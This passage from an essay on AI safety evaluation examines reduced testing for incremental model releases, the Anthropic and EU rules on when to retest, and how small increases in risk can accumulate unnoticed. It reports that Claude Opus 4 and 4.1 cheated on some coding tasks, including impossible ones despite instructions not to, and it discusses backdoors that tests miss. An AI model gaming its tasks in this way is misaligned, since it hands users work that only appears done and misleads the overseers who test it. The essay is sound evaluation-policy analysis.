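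Anthropic left out the most labour-intensive work: trials measuring how much the model helped people with dangerous tasks, expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out harmful behaviour) for catastrophic risks, and new pre-release tests by government partners. It also skipped a staff survey and one of its two sets of AI research tests. It said it did not repeat the government tests because the improvements were incremental and the results for Opus 4 remained relevant.

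| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to requests that break the usage policy | 97.27% | 98.76% |
| Refusals of harmless requests on sensitive topics | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| Cheating on coding tasks that invite it | 9% | 12% |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks, despite instructions not to | 19% | 18% |
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Cybersecurity challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |

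The new model cooperated with extreme misuse about 25% less often. But slight regressions on some tests led Anthropic to conclude that the model might be somewhat more likely to cheat in ordinary use. A developer who measured only capabilities would not have noticed this.

Retesting the old model was also useful. Anthropic first reported that Opus 4 cheated on 5% of the impossible tasks when told not to, then found an error and corrected the figure to 19%. The new model's 18% would have looked like a large deterioration from the original figure, but the two models cheated at about the same rate. The earlier assessment, though more thorough, had greatly understated the problem.

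This was a reduced audit of the whole model rather than an audit of only what changed, since Anthropic tested the complete new model and compared its scores with the old model's. In *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, the commentator thezvi accepts that there must be some threshold for full testing, since a tiny update should not require it. That seems right, but the tests Anthropic left out are also the ones most likely to reveal a danger that automated tests miss.

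### Comparison with the strongest model

A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* relies more on the company's judgement. Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis for a newly released model if it determines that the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. The policy does not define this with a number, whereas the 2025 version specified a fourfold increase in effective compute. The later version also requires a Risk Report covering all publicly deployed models every three to six months.

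Under this approach, a new release can improve greatly on its predecessor and still not count as an advance, because a stronger model already exists. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described it as substantially stronger than Opus 4.8, but judged its risks largely against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic says it may omit work such as human trials for models that do not push the capability frontier, because the results are unlikely to change the risk assessment. Opus 5 still went through extensive tests, including some by the UK AI Security Institute.

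The comparison is harder when the stronger model is not stronger at everything. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, and that catastrophic risk therefore remained low with its current safeguards. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that this conclusion requires Opus 4.8 to be no more capable than Mythos Preview on any relevant measure. Opus 4.8 did better on two tests related to chemical and biological weapons, one of them on evading DNA-order screening. Anthropic ran new evaluations of Opus 4.8 rather than assuming the models were equivalent, and it gave reasons to discount those two results. The objection is still a good one, because an attacker needs help with a particular task, and a model that ranks lower overall can be better at that task.

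Developers don't always reduce their testing for a new version. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company put GPT-5.5 through its full set of pre-release safety evaluations.

### What the rules assume

| Rule or practice | Measure of change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on modified models | Training compute | The original model |
| EU Code of Practice | Capability scores and the developer's judgement | A safe reference model |
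| Anthropic's 2025 policy | Capability scores, expressed as effective compute, and accumulated fine-tuning | The last model to undergo comprehensive testing |
| Anthropic's later policy | The developer's judgement of capability | All models with a published analysis of the relevant risks |

None of these rules relies on the superficial alignment hypothesis. Their justifications are reducing the burden on small businesses, keeping effort proportionate and avoiding repeat tests that have limited value. They compare a model with another released or assessed model, not with its own base model.

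The EU's compute threshold resembles premise 3, that a small change has small consequences, but the hypothesis is a reason to doubt the threshold. If most capabilities are already in the base model, a modifier may need very little compute to bring out a dangerous one.

The Code of Practice partly addresses this for models with systemic risk. It requires developers to match the skill of likely attackers at drawing out a model's capabilities, and to check how well safeguards withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning. These tests could reveal what an attacker might do with a few examples, but they would not predict every bad tendency a company might introduce by accident.

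### How small steps add up

Opus 4.8 came six weeks after Opus 4.7. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the model's 244-page system card, thezvi notes that incremental updates are arriving faster and chooses to focus on what changed. That is sensible for a busy reader, but testers who do the same at every release can miss a gradual decline.

Suppose a model cheats on 5% of tasks, and each release raises the rate by a tenth. The next model cheats on 5.5%. Two tests of 1,000 tasks each can easily differ by a full percentage point by chance, so the developer would probably see no meaningful change. After eight releases, or about a year at one every six weeks, the rate would be

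5% × 1.1⁸ ≈ 10.7%.

The developer could have approved every step in good faith while the rate more than doubled. Comparing the eighth release with the original model would make the increase easy to detect, because the difference is nearly six percentage points.

Anthropic's 2025 policy guarded against small capability gains adding up unnoticed by comparing each model with the last one to undergo comprehensive testing, not just the previous release. Three successive improvements, each equivalent to a 1.6-fold increase in effective compute, would together exceed the fourfold threshold, although none would alone. The six-month limit also covered accumulated fine-tuning that did not produce a large jump in scores.

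The Code of Practice leaves more room for risk to increase gradually. Its conditions do not prevent a model that qualified as similarly safe from becoming the reference for the next one, provided it has completed the required assessment and the AI Office has received its report. Each new model could then be slightly riskier than the last, even if no single increase is material.

A fixed reference helps only with behaviour that the developer measures. It won't reveal a backdoor that the tests miss and later releases inherit. A periodic full audit would examine the current model without relying on earlier approvals. Auditors would use new tests and the latest methods for drawing out capabilities, repeat the human trials and bring in outside experts. They could still miss the backdoor, but they would have another chance to find it.

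Existing periodic reviews don't necessarily go that far. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its publicly deployed models, but the company can analyse similar ones together. The Code generally requires an updated report every six months for a developer's most capable models, but lets the developer reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. It also waives the update for a model that is similarly safe or safer on every identified risk, so a model that had a lighter check at release can also be exempt from the later update.

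If a developer released a model every six weeks and ran a full audit every six months, about four releases would reach users between audits. The developer could shorten that gap by also running a full audit whenever the total change in the model's capabilities or tendencies since the last audit passed a set limit.
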